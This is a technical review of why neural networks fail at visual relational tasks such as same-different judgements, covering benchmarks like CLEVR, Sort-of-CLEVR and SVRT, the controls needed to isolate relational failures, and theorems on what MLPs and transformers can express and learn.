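# Why neural networks fail at visual relational reasoning, and how to tell data, feature-learning and architecture causes apart

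## Checking that the failure is really about relations

Neural networks that recognise objects well have often failed on relational questions, whose answers depend on comparing two or more objects and not on one object's attributes. Such a question may ask whether two shapes are the same, or which object is nearest to another. Researchers have blamed the failures on too little training data, on features that training does not adapt enough, and on limits built into the architecture. Features are the internal numbers into which a network turns an image before it answers. The architecture is the network's fixed wiring, as opposed to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

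A network can also score badly on relational questions for reasons that have nothing to do with relations. It may fail to recognise the objects or misread the question, or the images in the relational part of the test may simply be harder than the others. A score can also overstate the network's ability, since random guessing answers half of yes-or-no questions correctly on average. Before asking whether data, features or architecture caused a failure, an investigator therefore needs a control, meaning a second condition that shares as much as possible with the relational task except the relation itself. The controls in the field's best-known experiments differ a good deal in how well they isolate the relation.

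### CLEVR and the question-only baseline

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a visual question-answering test that lets researchers trace a wrong answer to the kind of step that failed. Each of its 100,000 computer-rendered images shows three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The objects are deliberately simple so that recognition is easy and reasoning is the hard part.

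The generator keeps a complete record of every scene, and each question is written both in English and as a small program that runs on that record. "How many red things are there?" becomes a program that takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The outermost operation, here counting, determines the question's type. Questions come from 90 templates, and filling a template at random produces many bad ones. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. If the scene has only one cube, a network could ignore the sphere and still find the cube. The generator searches for fillings that avoid both faults, then discards questions until the possible answers within each template are about equally common.

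To test how well this balancing worked, Johnson and colleagues ran two baselines that never receive the image. One always gives the most common training answer for the question's type. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the question word by word, trained only on questions and answers. A system can match these two baselines' scores without vision. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) lists the exact figures, with human answers for comparison. The two systems that do receive the image combine the LSTM with features from a convolutional neural network (CNN), and the better one adds attention, which gives more weight to the image regions relevant to the question.

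| Test accuracy on CLEVR (%) | Overall | Attribute query | Attribute comparison | Counting | Existence | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 86.5 |
| Most common answer | 41.8 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 34.6 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| LSTM, question only | 46.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 41.7 | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| CNN + LSTM | 52.3 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| CNN + LSTM + attention | 68.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 71.1 | 73.5 |

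Most of the evidence comes from comparing the second and third columns. The attention system scores 85.3% on questions about the size, colour, material or shape of one object, nearly 50 points above guessing. On the same kind of scene, it scores 52.3% on questions about whether two objects share such an attribute ("Is the cube the same size as the sphere?"), where guessing gives 50%. Since the system can report these attributes for single objects, a failure to perceive them does not explain why it cannot compare them.

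The number-comparison column shows why the question-only baseline matters. These questions ask which of two sets of objects is larger, and the answers are evenly balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The LSTM reaches 69.8% without an image. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the size of a set correlates with the length of its description, since there tend to be fewer large red rubber cubes than cubes. The CNN + LSTM system, which also receives the image, scores 67.1%. This is well above chance but below the question-only baseline, so it is not evidence that the system has learned to compare quantities in the image.

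Johnson and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in the image. A question about a purple cube in front of a metal sphere can be answered without the relation if only one purple cube lies in the front half of the image. They found such questions by re-running each question's program with "in front of the sphere" replaced by "in the front half of the image", and listing those whose answer stayed the same. With these questions excluded, the attention system did significantly worse on attribute queries that involve spatial relations. No system then beat the question-only LSTM on counting questions, or always giving the most common answer on existence questions. Part of the systems' apparent skill with "left of" and "behind" had come from using an object's region of the image instead of its position relative to another object.

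Johnson and colleagues made a similar check on question length. They removed from each question's program the steps that made no difference to the answer for that image, and found that every system's accuracy on attribute queries fell as the number of remaining steps rose. Accuracy was unrelated to the number of steps in the full program, which on its own would suggest that long chains of reasoning are no harder than short ones.

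These results do not identify the cause. The CNN in these experiments had learned its features from ImageNet photographs, and its weights stayed fixed. When Santoro and colleagues trained a version of the attention system end to end with tuned settings, accuracy on attribute comparison rose to 75.4%. The 2016 figures therefore show that systems with frozen features failed specifically at comparison, but not that the design is incapable of it.

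### Sort-of-CLEVR and what 63% means

CLEVR's question types do not cleanly separate relational from non-relational questions. An attribute query, for example, may ask for the colour of the object to the right of the red sphere, which involves a relation. Santoro and colleagues made a smaller dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, to separate the two kinds of question. It has 10,000 images of 75 by 75 pixels, including 200 held back for validation. Each image contains six objects in six different colours, each a square or a circle. Every image comes with ten non-relational and ten relational questions, coded as 11-bit strings so that a network does not have to parse English.

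The non-relational questions ask for the shape of the object of a given colour, whether it is on the left or the right, and whether it is at the top or the bottom. The relational ones ask for the shape of the object nearest to or farthest from that object, and how many objects share its shape. A CNN followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a stack of fully connected layers) exceeded 94% on the non-relational questions but levelled off at 63% on the relational ones, and scored 52.3% on the nearest and farthest questions. Santoro and colleagues' relation network, which applies one small network to every pair of image locations, exceeded 94% on both kinds.

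This is a tighter control than CLEVR's because both halves use the same images, network and coding of the questions. Success on the non-relational half shows that the network can pick out an object by colour and read its shape. But the relational half may require more precise positions. A network can answer "left or right?" from a rough position, whereas finding the nearest of five objects may depend on a difference of a few pixels. We therefore can't tell from the 94% whether the network's features held positions precisely enough for the relational questions. A better-matched control would require the network to report an object's coordinates.

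The figure of 63% also needs a floor, and Santoro and colleagues do not give one. The following arithmetic is not theirs. Nearest and farthest questions have two possible answers, square or circle, so guessing yields 50% on each. For counting, each of the other five objects matches the reference object's shape with probability one half. The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 matches are then 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 out of 32, and the best fixed guess is right 10 times in 32, or about 31%. If the three types are equally common, the floor for relational questions as a whole is

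(50 + 50 + 31.25) / 3 ≈ 44%.

Under the same assumption, (52.3 + 52.3 + *c*) / 3 = 63, where *c* is the missing score for counting, so *c* is about 84%. The exact value depends on the mix of questions. If half of them were counting questions, *c* would be about 74%, but it is above 63% under any mix.

The CNN with an MLP was well above guessing on counting questions but close to guessing on the other two relational types, whereas Santoro and colleagues conclude that powerful CNNs lack a general capacity for relational questions. Counting may be easier because the network doesn't have to pair objects off. It can tally the squares and circles in the whole image, identify the reference object's shape and report the matching tally. Finding the nearest object has no such shortcut, because the network must work out each object's distance from the reference object and compare the distances. Someone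 who saw only the 63% would diagnose a moderate weakness with relations in general and miss an almost total failure on distance.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, raise a different objection to Sort-of-CLEVR. Its six colours and two shapes make only 12 possible objects, so a network might memorise combinations. Sort-of-CLEVR also has no questions about whether two items are the same in every respect and no way to make the images more varied while keeping the rule fixed, both of which their own experiments include.

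### SVRT and PSVRT: the same images under two rules

Kim and colleagues began with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 tasks that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011 to compare people with machines. In each task, images of simple black outlines fall into two classes according to a hidden rule. The rule in problem 1 is that two shapes are identical apart from their position, and in problem 9 that the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. Kim and colleagues generated two million images per problem, half for training and half for testing. For each problem, they trained nine CNNs, with two, four or six convolutional layers and three filter sizes, and reported the best one.

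Networks did uniformly worse on problems whose description contains a word like "same" or "identical" than on spatial problems, which concern position, touching or containment. On the hardest same-different problems, numbers 20 and 7, even the best network stayed close to chance after a million examples. People needed about six examples, on average, to grasp problem 20. The best and worst of the nine networks differed by less than 10 points on the spatial problems, but deeper networks did markedly better on the same-different ones. Because they tested nine designs, Kim and colleagues could reject the suspicion that earlier studies had merely picked bad settings.

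*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) gives a shorter account of the same experiment, and *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) lists the individual scores, taken from the earlier paper's graph. These scores average about 67% for the 11 problems that involve comparing shapes and 97% for the other 12, a gap of 30 points. The 2020 review also lists estimated human scores and those of a boosted classifier with hand-made features from 2011. The gap is about nine points for people and six for the classifier, so the same-different images are far harder for these CNNs but not for every learner.

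Each SVRT problem has its own images, which differ in the number, size and layout of their shapes, so a problem might be hard because of its images rather than its rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and built a parametric version, PSVRT, to address it. Each PSVRT image contains small square patches of random black and white pixels on a blank background. It has one label for whether at least two patches are identical (the same-different rule) and another for whether the patches lie side by side or one above the other (the spatial rule). Because both tasks use the same images, any difference in difficulty must come from the rule.

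PSVRT also has three adjustable parameters: the size of the patches (3 to 7 pixels across), the size of the image area in which they may fall (30 to 180 pixels across) and the number of patches (2 to 6). Kim and colleagues first found a CNN with four convolutional layers that could learn both rules at one setting. They then trained it from scratch at each of the other settings, ten times with different random initial weights, on 20 million images per run. They recorded accuracy throughout training and measured the area under that curve, which is high when a network learns early and reaches high final accuracy. They used no separate test set, but the generator makes new images throughout training, so training accuracy already measures accuracy on unseen images.

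Under the spatial rule, every run in all settings started learning immediately and soon approached 100% accuracy. Under the same-different rule, accuracy either jumped abruptly from chance at some point or stayed there. Among the runs that did learn, the area under the curve fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the image area or the number of patches grew. Runs were also less likely to learn as the image area grew, and beyond 60 pixels more than half stayed at chance. Patch size made no visible difference. A wider network and a deeper one both reached higher accuracy when they learned, but they more often failed to learn, and the trend remained.

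From these curves Kim and colleagues inferred that the networks memorise. If a network had learned the rule "identical patches", its curve should stay flat as things the rule ignores, such as the patches' positions on the canvas, vary more. The curve stayed flat under the spatial rule but fell under the same-different rule, as one would expect if the network stored a separate solution for each case and ran out of room. Kim and colleagues propose that it stores "subtraction templates", filters that add up one region and subtract the other, so that a result near zero signals a match. Each template works for any pattern, but only for one particular displacement between the two patches. Going from a 30-pixel to a 180-pixel area multiplies the possible displacements roughly 44 times, and this severely impaired learning. Going from 3-pixel to 7-pixel patches multiplies the possible patterns by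 about a trillion, but this had no effect. These results fit templates for arrangements and count strongly against memorised patterns.

A drop in accuracy on more varied images does not prove memorisation, because a network might learn a general rule and still need more examples for them. The effect of patch number also fits memorisation poorly. By Kim and colleagues' own reasoning, a network using templates should handle extra patches with little added difficulty, yet accuracy fell. When they gave the network each patch in a separate image, the difficulty with larger areas almost vanished, which suggests that the network struggled more with keeping the objects apart than with comparing them.

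Stabinger and colleagues also point to a flaw in the images. Patches that differ usually have different numbers of black pixels, so a network can compare totals and ignore the patterns. Two random 4-by-4 patches have equal totals about 14% of the time, so a network that compared only totals would be right on every "same" image and 86% of the "different" ones, or 93% overall with two patches. With 7-by-7 patches it would reach 96%, which could be another reason why larger patches did no harm. The flaw does not explain why some runs stayed at chance, because those runs failed to learn even the very easy comparison of two totals.

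### Changing the style of the shapes

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that other researchers cited the SVRT result as evidence that feedforward networks cannot learn same-different relations. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on 28,000 images per problem, and it passed 90% accuracy on every problem. The claim was therefore wrong about what CNNs can fit, but it remained unclear whether the deeper network had learned to compare shapes or had learned something narrower about SVRT outlines.

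Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, addressed this by changing the drawings and keeping the relation. They trained ResNet networks on SVRT problem 1, then tested them on new images from that problem and on images in nine other styles. Some styles were close to the originals, such as irregular polygons or outlines with a gap. Others used filled shapes, coloured lines, arrows, or a pair of open squares joined into a single bent line. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher output to a randomly chosen "same" image than to a randomly chosen "different" one, which is 0.5 at chance. The AUC is a lenient measure because a network's score doesn't fall if only its cut-off between the two answers has shifted in the new style.

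All the networks exceeded 0.9 on new images in the original style. ResNet-50 also did well on the three styles most similar to the original. On coloured lines, filled shapes, bent lines and arrows, it scored 0.7 or below, which Puebla and Bowers class as poor. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same general pattern.

A drop of this kind does not by itself show a problem with relations, because networks also lose accuracy on unfamiliar images in many tasks that don't involve relations. Johnson and colleagues showed this with CLEVR by training systems on scenes in which cubes came in four of the colours and cylinders in the other four, then testing them with the palettes swapped. The attention system's accuracy at naming the colour of a cube or cylinder, which is a question about a single object, fell from 85% to 51%. An out-of-distribution test of relational reasoning, meaning one on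 images that differ in kind from the training images, therefore needs a second, non-relational task on the same new images.

Puebla and Bowers supplied one in later simulations, where the networks also learned to say whether the lower object was to the right or the left of the upper object. In the most demanding version, the networks were trained on both tasks in all ten styles and then tested on four new styles. Every network was at ceiling on the position task, even in the new styles, so the networks could evidently locate the new objects. On the same-different task, the results were acceptable for rectangles but poor for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The networks tended to answer "same" when the objects differed. The failure on connected squares is especially informative because these are the bent lines from training with one horizontal stroke added.

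Even this does not isolate style completely. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks* (Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2021) points out that SVRT's generator draws two "different" shapes independently, and that they seldom look even roughly alike. A rough resemblance is therefore nearly always enough to answer "same". In several of Puebla and Bowers's styles, the "different" pairs are nearly identical: an arrow with its heads reversed, a rectangle with one side a few pixels longer, two circles with swapped positions. A network that had learned to detect only rough resemblance would call all of these "same", which is the error Puebla and Bowers found. The coloured and filled shapes have no such nearly identical pairs, so the failures there do point to style. But when Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50 on nine styles and tested it on the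 tenth, it handled those two and still did poorly on the bent lines, where the "different" pairs are mirror images. Much of the failure that remains after richer training may therefore be in exact comparison rather than in transfer between styles. Varying the style and the similarity of the "different" pairs separately would distinguish the two.

Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations are beyond current deep CNNs. Their 2023 follow-up, *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, tested a ResNet-50 and five newer designs on 14 styles, and none did well on all of them. Other results go against the conclusion. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports learning that carries over to new shapes. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports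 that the same CNN architectures that fail under ordinary training succeed after meta-learning, which trains a network across many related tasks. The style test is best taken as a test of what a particular trained network has learned, since it cannot show what the architecture could learn.

### When the success is spurious

Good scores need the same controls, as matrix puzzles show most clearly. In these puzzles, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a three-by-three grid of panels follows some rule, and the solver picks the missing last panel from eight candidates. RAVEN, a large computer-generated collection from 2019, made its seven wrong candidates by changing one attribute of the right answer at a time. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong ones are a small black triangle, a large grey triangle, a large black square and so on. Most of the candidates are large,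 most are black and most are triangles, so the right answer is the one with the majority value on every attribute. A network can find it without looking at the grid, and networks that received only the candidates scored far above the one-in-eight guessing rate. Later versions of the dataset removed this shortcut by spreading the attribute values evenly over the candidates.

One extra training run, with only the answer panels as input, exposes this. Barrett and colleagues had used this control in 2018 for an earlier dataset, the Procedurally Generated Matrices. According to the review by Stabinger and colleagues, a ResNet given only the answer panels reached 22%, where guessing gives 12.5%. A plain CNN given the whole puzzle reached 33%. It therefore beat the answer-only model by 11 points, about half its 20.5-point margin over guessing.

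SVRT also contains shortcuts. Problems 6, 16 and 17 should require a network to compare shapes, yet LeNet, a small CNN from 1989, scored 76%, 98% and 75% on them while staying near chance on most other same-different problems. Stabinger and colleagues traced these scores to additional information in the images that made comparison unnecessary. A much higher score on one problem than on similar ones is often the first sign of a shortcut.

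Success can also depend on presenting the images in a convenient way. The emergent symbol binding network, a recurrent network with an external memory, had a reputation for learning same-different relations that generalize to new objects. When Puebla and Bowers tested it in 2023, it performed at chance on every dataset, including the one it was trained on. It could learn the task only when each object was shown in a separate image and exactly centred.

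### Controls to run

- Work out the guessing rate for each question type separately, and report accuracy by type. An average can hide one type at chance behind another at 84%.
- Train the same system without the image, and for multiple-choice tasks without the question. Use the higher of these scores and the guessing rate as the floor.
- Ask non-relational questions about the same images, at the precision that the relational questions require. If the relation depends on distance, test position finely.
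- Where possible, label identical images by two rules, one the relation under suspicion and the other a relation that the network is known to learn.
- Look for cheap substitutes, such as pixel totals, position in the frame or rough resemblance. Calculate what each would score, then remove it or exclude the questions it answers.
- Test in a new style with a companion task on the same images, and vary the closeness of the "different" pairs independently of the style.
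- Repeat each training run from several random starts and count the runs that never leave chance, since an average over all runs mixes total failures with good solutions.

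## Testing for an inherent limit: can the network express and learn the relation?

Once the controls have shown that a network fails at the relation itself, the most sweeping explanation is that its architecture cannot handle relations. "Cannot" may mean any of three things:

- No setting of the weights computes the relation, so the network cannot express it.
- Suitable weights exist, but gradient descent does not find them. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.)
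- Gradient descent finds weights that work on the training items but not on new ones.

Only the failure to express the relation depends on the architecture alone. The other two failures also depend on the training method and the data, so they are inherent limits only if no choice of method or data would fix them.

### Building a network that computes same-different

Producing one set of weights that solves the task refutes the claim that none can. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, did this for the same-different task with an MLP of only four hidden units. The network receives two objects, z and z′, each a list of *d* numbers. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If *s* is the sum of the numbers in z, and *s*′ the sum of those in z′, the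 units work as follows.

| Hidden unit | Weights on z | Weights on z′ | Output | Weight of this output in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all +1 | all +1 | max(0, *s* + *s*′) | +1 |
| 2 | all −1 | all −1 | max(0, −*s* − *s*′) | +1 |
| 3 | all +1 | all −1 | max(0, *s* − *s*′) | −ρ |
| 4 | all −1 | all +1 | max(0, *s*′ − *s*) | −ρ |

Units 1 and 2 together give the absolute value of *s* + *s*′, and units 3 and 4 that of *s* − *s*′. The network's output is therefore

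f = |*s* + *s*′| − ρ |*s* − *s*′|,

and a positive output means "same".

If z = (0.6, −0.2), z′ = (0.3, 0.4) and ρ = 10, the coordinates sum to 0.4 for z and 0.7 for z′. For the pair (z, z), the output is 0.8 − 10 × 0 = 0.8, so the network correctly answers "same". For (z, z′), it is 1.1 − 10 × 0.3 = −1.9, so the network correctly answers "different".

The network compares only the sums, so it fails when two different objects have equal sums. The object (0.1, 0.3) also sums to 0.4, so pairing it with z wrongly gives 0.8 again. Nearly equal sums cause the same error. With z as one object, the network answers "same" whenever the other object's sum is between about 0.33 and 0.49.

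Tong and Pehlevan calculated how often this happens when the numbers in each object are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Then *s* + *s*′ and *s* − *s*′ are independent and equally spread, so a point with these two values as coordinates is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The network is right about a different pair when that direction is within arctan(ρ) of the *s* − *s*′ axis, out of a possible 90 degrees, so its accuracy on different pairs is (2/π) arctan(ρ), with the angle in radians. That is 50% at ρ = 1, about 94% at ρ = 10 and about 99.4% at ρ = 100. Raising ρ doesn't reduce accuracy on same pairs, because the second term is zero for them.

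A slightly larger network avoids the error. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) uses two hidden units for each of the *d* positions, one for the difference between the two objects at that position and one for its negative. The units' outputs sum to the total absolute difference, which is zero only if the objects are identical. For (0.6, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3), the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so this network tells the two apart.

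Other networks have no weights that can express the relation. Suppose a network scores small windows of an image separately and adds up the scores, and no window is large enough to touch both objects. Its output is then g(a) + h(b), where a is the object on the left and b the one on the right. To tell "same" from "different" for two shapes A and B, it needs g(A) + h(A) and g(B) + h(B) to lie above its cut-off, and g(A) + h(B) and g(B) + h(A) to lie below it. But both pairs of outputs have the same sum, so no choice of g and h can meet these conditions. A linear classifier that receives two objects' features side by side fails for the same reason. This limit is inherent because it does not depend on the data or training.

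### From Marcus's argument to a theorem

The claim that networks fail on new items is older than the image experiments. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, observed that people apply universal rules to unfamiliar items. If people are told that glork implies frum, and then told "glork", they infer "frum". Marcus argued that a neural network could do this only by generalising outside the space of its training examples, and that the kinds of network then popular could not learn to do so. A later book chapter, Marcus (2003), often uses the identity function, f(x) = x, as an example. Every new input to this function has a new output, so memorised answers don't help.

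Geiger and colleagues explain why such failures occur with one-hot codes, a common way of coding the input. Each possible symbol has its own input unit, which is 1 when that symbol is present and 0 otherwise. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. If a symbol never appears in training, its unit is always 0, so the weights leading from it keep their random starting values. When the symbol appears in a test, the network's answer depends on those random weights.

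Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved this for MLPs in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* The MLP receives a string of one-hot encoded symbols, with a separate block of input units for each position. The label depends only on which positions hold equal symbols. For same-different, AA and BB have the label +1, and AB and BA have the label −1.

The proof uses a symmetry between two symbols, C and D, that never occur in training. The string CC switches on the C unit in both positions, while CD switches on the C unit in the first position and the D unit in the second. Swapping the C and D units in the second position only changes no training example, because both units are 0 in all of them. The swap also doesn't affect how likely any set of starting weights is, because the weights are independent draws from one normal distribution. Training therefore produces each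 set of final weights as often as its swapped counterpart. Since the swap turns CC into CD, the network's outputs for the two strings have the same distribution across random starts.

So an MLP that answers "same" to CC in 70% of training runs also answers "same" to CD in 70% of them, and its average accuracy on the two is 50%. Formally, the expected squared error on at least one of the two strings is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0. This holds for any depth and any amount of training, however much the network's features change, and for several training methods, including Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that weights that generalise do exist, since a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function, but they prove that training does not reliably find them.

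They also prove that a transformer can generalise to unseen symbols on all tasks of this kind, given enough varied data. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, compares the items in its input with one another. It can use these comparisons to identify which positions hold equal symbols, and this pattern stays the same if every symbol gets a new name. However, they also prove that very wide transformers fail to learn to copy a symbol that they have not seen before.

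### Whether the symmetry holds for pixels

The proof works on images only if some swap of pixels leaves every training image unchanged but turns a "same" test image into a "different" one. The swapped pixels must therefore have matched each other in every training image. New shapes rarely meet this condition, because they are made of pixels that the training shapes already used.

The symmetry quickly disappears as random training patterns are added. Consider a patch of 3 by 3 random black and white pixels at a fixed place in the image. Two given pixels match in all of ten random training patterns with probability 1 in 1,024. The patch has 36 pairs of pixels, so the chance that any pair matches in all ten patterns is at most about 3.5%. With 20 patterns, it is at most about 0.003%. Once the symmetry is gone, this proof that the network won't generalise no longer applies, although the network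 may still fail to generalise for other reasons.

The theorem still applies in some visual settings. If one side of every training image is blank, an MLP's weights for the pixels there stay untrained, and it will fail when a test image puts both shapes on that side. The same happens if an object recogniser passes on only a one-hot code for each object's category and the test includes new categories. The theorem does not cover CNNs. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, so swapping two pixels is not equivalent to swapping two sets of weights.

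Boix-Adserà and colleagues nevertheless present their result as a proof of a failure that Kim and colleagues had found by experiment. But their theorem is about how MLPs treat symbols missing from the training data, so it cannot explain why many of Kim and colleagues' runs, which trained CNNs on images, never rose above chance even during training.

### MLPs that do generalise to unseen items

Geiger and colleagues tested the claim about new items using training and test sets that had no objects in common. Each object was a list of ten random numbers, so every input unit was active throughout training. An MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units saw a stream of pairs, half of them identical, and never saw the same pair twice. On 500 test items, it beat chance almost at once and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 training examples. These figures come from the best of many training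 settings, which is appropriate for testing whether an MLP can learn the task at all. Geiger and colleagues agree with Marcus that networks fail with one-hot codes, but attribute the failure to the code.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, showed that a network can learn the relation even from one-hot symbols if it first converts them with an embedding table. The table assigns each symbol a list of numbers, initially random, and uses the same list wherever the symbol appears. The proof no longer applies because exchanging C and D in the table affects both positions at once, so CC becomes DD, which is still a "same" string. They also point out that Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave such a table to their transformer but not to their MLP, so the contrast between the two theorems is partly due to how the inputs were encoded.

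An MLP with an embedding table was trained on the same-different task using half of a set of symbols, then tested on the other half. It performed well above chance once the full set contained more than about 500 symbols, and almost perfectly beyond about 4,000. The MLP needed far more variety than a person would, but it did generalise to symbols it had never seen.

The 2024 paper also compares MLPs with transformers on three relational tasks from psychology, in which the objects are points in a plane:

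- In match-to-sample, the network sees five points spaced evenly around a circle, plus a sixth, and must say which of the five is nearest to the sixth.
- In the sphere oddball task, it must find the one point out of six that lies away from a cluster.
- In the line oddball task, it must find the one point out of six that lies off a line.

At equal training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, the MLPs beat the transformers by a wide margin on match-to-sample and sphere oddball and by a small one on line oddball. The MLPs also continued to do well when the circle was larger or smaller at test time than in training, or the odd point lay farther out, while the transformers got worse.

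Tong and Pehlevan trained the networks on match-to-sample with the five points always in clockwise order, then tested them with the points in random order. No model generalised well, not even a special MLP whose only inputs were the dot products of the sixth point with each of the five. (The dot product measures how closely two points agree in direction.) The special MLP's failure is striking because it could have solved the task in any order by picking the largest of its five inputs.

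Tong and Pehlevan do not explain the result, but the geometry suggests a reason. When the points are in order, all five dot products follow from the distance and angle of the sixth point. The inputs therefore fill only a flat, two-dimensional slice of the five-dimensional input space, and training adjusts the weights only for that slice. A random order produces inputs outside the slice, and the network's response to them still depends partly on its initial weights. The unused one-hot units cause the other failure in the same way. In both cases, more varied training data would be the obvious remedy, so neither failure shows the architecture is at fault.

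Points in a plane are much simpler than images, and these networks had unlimited fresh data. In 2025, Tong and Pehlevan came closer to the visual problem by training MLPs on the raw pixels of PSVRT images. When training changed the features strongly, the networks learned to compare patterns that were not in the training set. But the patches always lay on a coarse grid, so there were far fewer arrangements to learn than in Kim and colleagues' version.

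### Parity: when training misses weights that exist

Parity is the standard example of a function that a network can express but gradient descent fails to learn. The input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of the values at certain chosen positions, which is +1 if the number of −1s there is even and −1 if it is odd. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that an MLP with one hidden layer can compute this exactly, using one more ReLU unit than there are chosen positions. The data also contain enough information to learn the function, because an algorithm that solves a system of linear equations can identify the chosen positions from a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*.

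In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose the positions at random and trained an MLP that was more than wide enough. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as *d* grew, and at about *d* = 30 the network did no better than chance within a reasonable time.

They attribute this to the gradient, which determines the direction each weight moves during training but hardly depends on which positions matter. There are 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible parity functions, and any two of them are uncorrelated because they agree on exactly half of all inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that for any network, the variance of the gradient across these possible targets is at most *C*/2<sup>*d*</sup>, where *C* depends on the network and its current weights. At *d* = 30, this bound is about a billionth of *C*.

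They also built an image version, in which each example consisted of *k* small pictures of a slanted line and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. A CNN processed each picture, and an MLP combined the results. Trained only on the final label, the system learned the task for *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 but failed completely at *k* = 3, even after 20,000 training steps. When it also received the correct slope for each picture during training, 2,500 steps were enough. The architecture could therefore represent a solution, and changing the training signal was enough for the system to learn it.

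The case *k* = 2 matters most here because finding the parity of two slopes means judging whether the two lines slope the same way, which is a same-different question. The network learned this case without help. Parity becomes hard as the number of items grows, so its difficulty does not explain why a network would fail to compare just two shapes.

### What a proof of impossibility must state

Parity also shows how much such results depend on their conditions. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an almost uninformative gradient does not by itself prove that gradient descent must fail, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on individual examples. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies to a target picked at random from a huge family, whereas same-different is a single fixed function. Shoshani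 and Shamir observe that no fixed function is hard for every method, because a method could simply output that function. A proof that a fixed function is hard to learn must therefore specify the network and the training method.

Even the distribution of the starting weights can decide the outcome. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) compares two such distributions for the same MLP, trained by the same method on the parity of all *d* inputs. If each starting weight in the hidden layer is +1 or −1 at random, the number of training steps needed grows only as a power of *d*. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the number grows exponentially with *d*.

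The conditions of the two theorems closest to a claim of inherent limits are as follows.

| Condition | Boix-Adserà and colleagues | Shoshani and Shamir |
|---|---|---|
| Network | MLP of any depth | MLP with one hidden layer of ReLUs |
| Input | One-hot symbols, a separate block for each position | Lists of +1 and −1, all equally likely |
| Starting weights | Independent normal draws | Independent normal draws |
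| Training | Gradient descent, Adam and similar methods | Gradient descent with added random noise |
| Data | Any amount, but without the test symbols | Unlimited |
| What fails | Accuracy on unseen symbols | Any useful progress on a large parity |

A proof must also specify the sizes at which it applies. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem applies only if the number of chosen positions exceeds a threshold. For 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, 10,000 training steps and noise with a variance of 1/1,000, their formula gives a threshold of about 1,276 positions. The input has only 1,000, so the theorem does not cover a network of that size, although much smaller networks already fail in experiments.

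A CNN that learns from images of two shapes meets neither theorem's conditions. Showing that it has an inherent limit would require either an argument that holds for all weights, like the one about separate windows, or a proof that assumes the network's actual input, starting weights and training method. Without either, a failure to learn is evidence only about the training methods and data tried so far.

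## Testing the training procedure with the network and data held fixed

To test whether the training method is at fault, an investigator can keep the network and images fixed and change only how the network is trained. The investigator can decide whether to try this before collecting more data by checking accuracy on the training images, which every training run already produces.

### Reading the training accuracy

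If a network scores 50% on its own yes-or-no training questions, which is chance, either no set of weights fits them or training has not found one. A shortage of examples is not the cause, because a network with too few examples typically fits the images it has seen and fails on new ones. Adding examples of the same kind also leaves fewer sets of weights that fit, since any weights that fit 80,000 images also fit the first 20,000.

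*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) reports both training and test results for a task with pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains three pentominoes, each in one of four orientations and two sizes, and the network must classify whether all three have the same shape. The structured network in the last two rows applies the same small MLP to each of 64 blocks of the image and passes the outputs to a second MLP.

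| Accuracy (%), training / test | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 49.4 / 50.2 | 50.6 / 50.2 | 49.8 / 50.2 |
| CNN with maxout units | 85.5 / 50.5 | 100 / 49.9 | 100 / 55.4 |
| Structured network | 100 / 51.4 | 100 / 64.0 | 100 / 87.6 |
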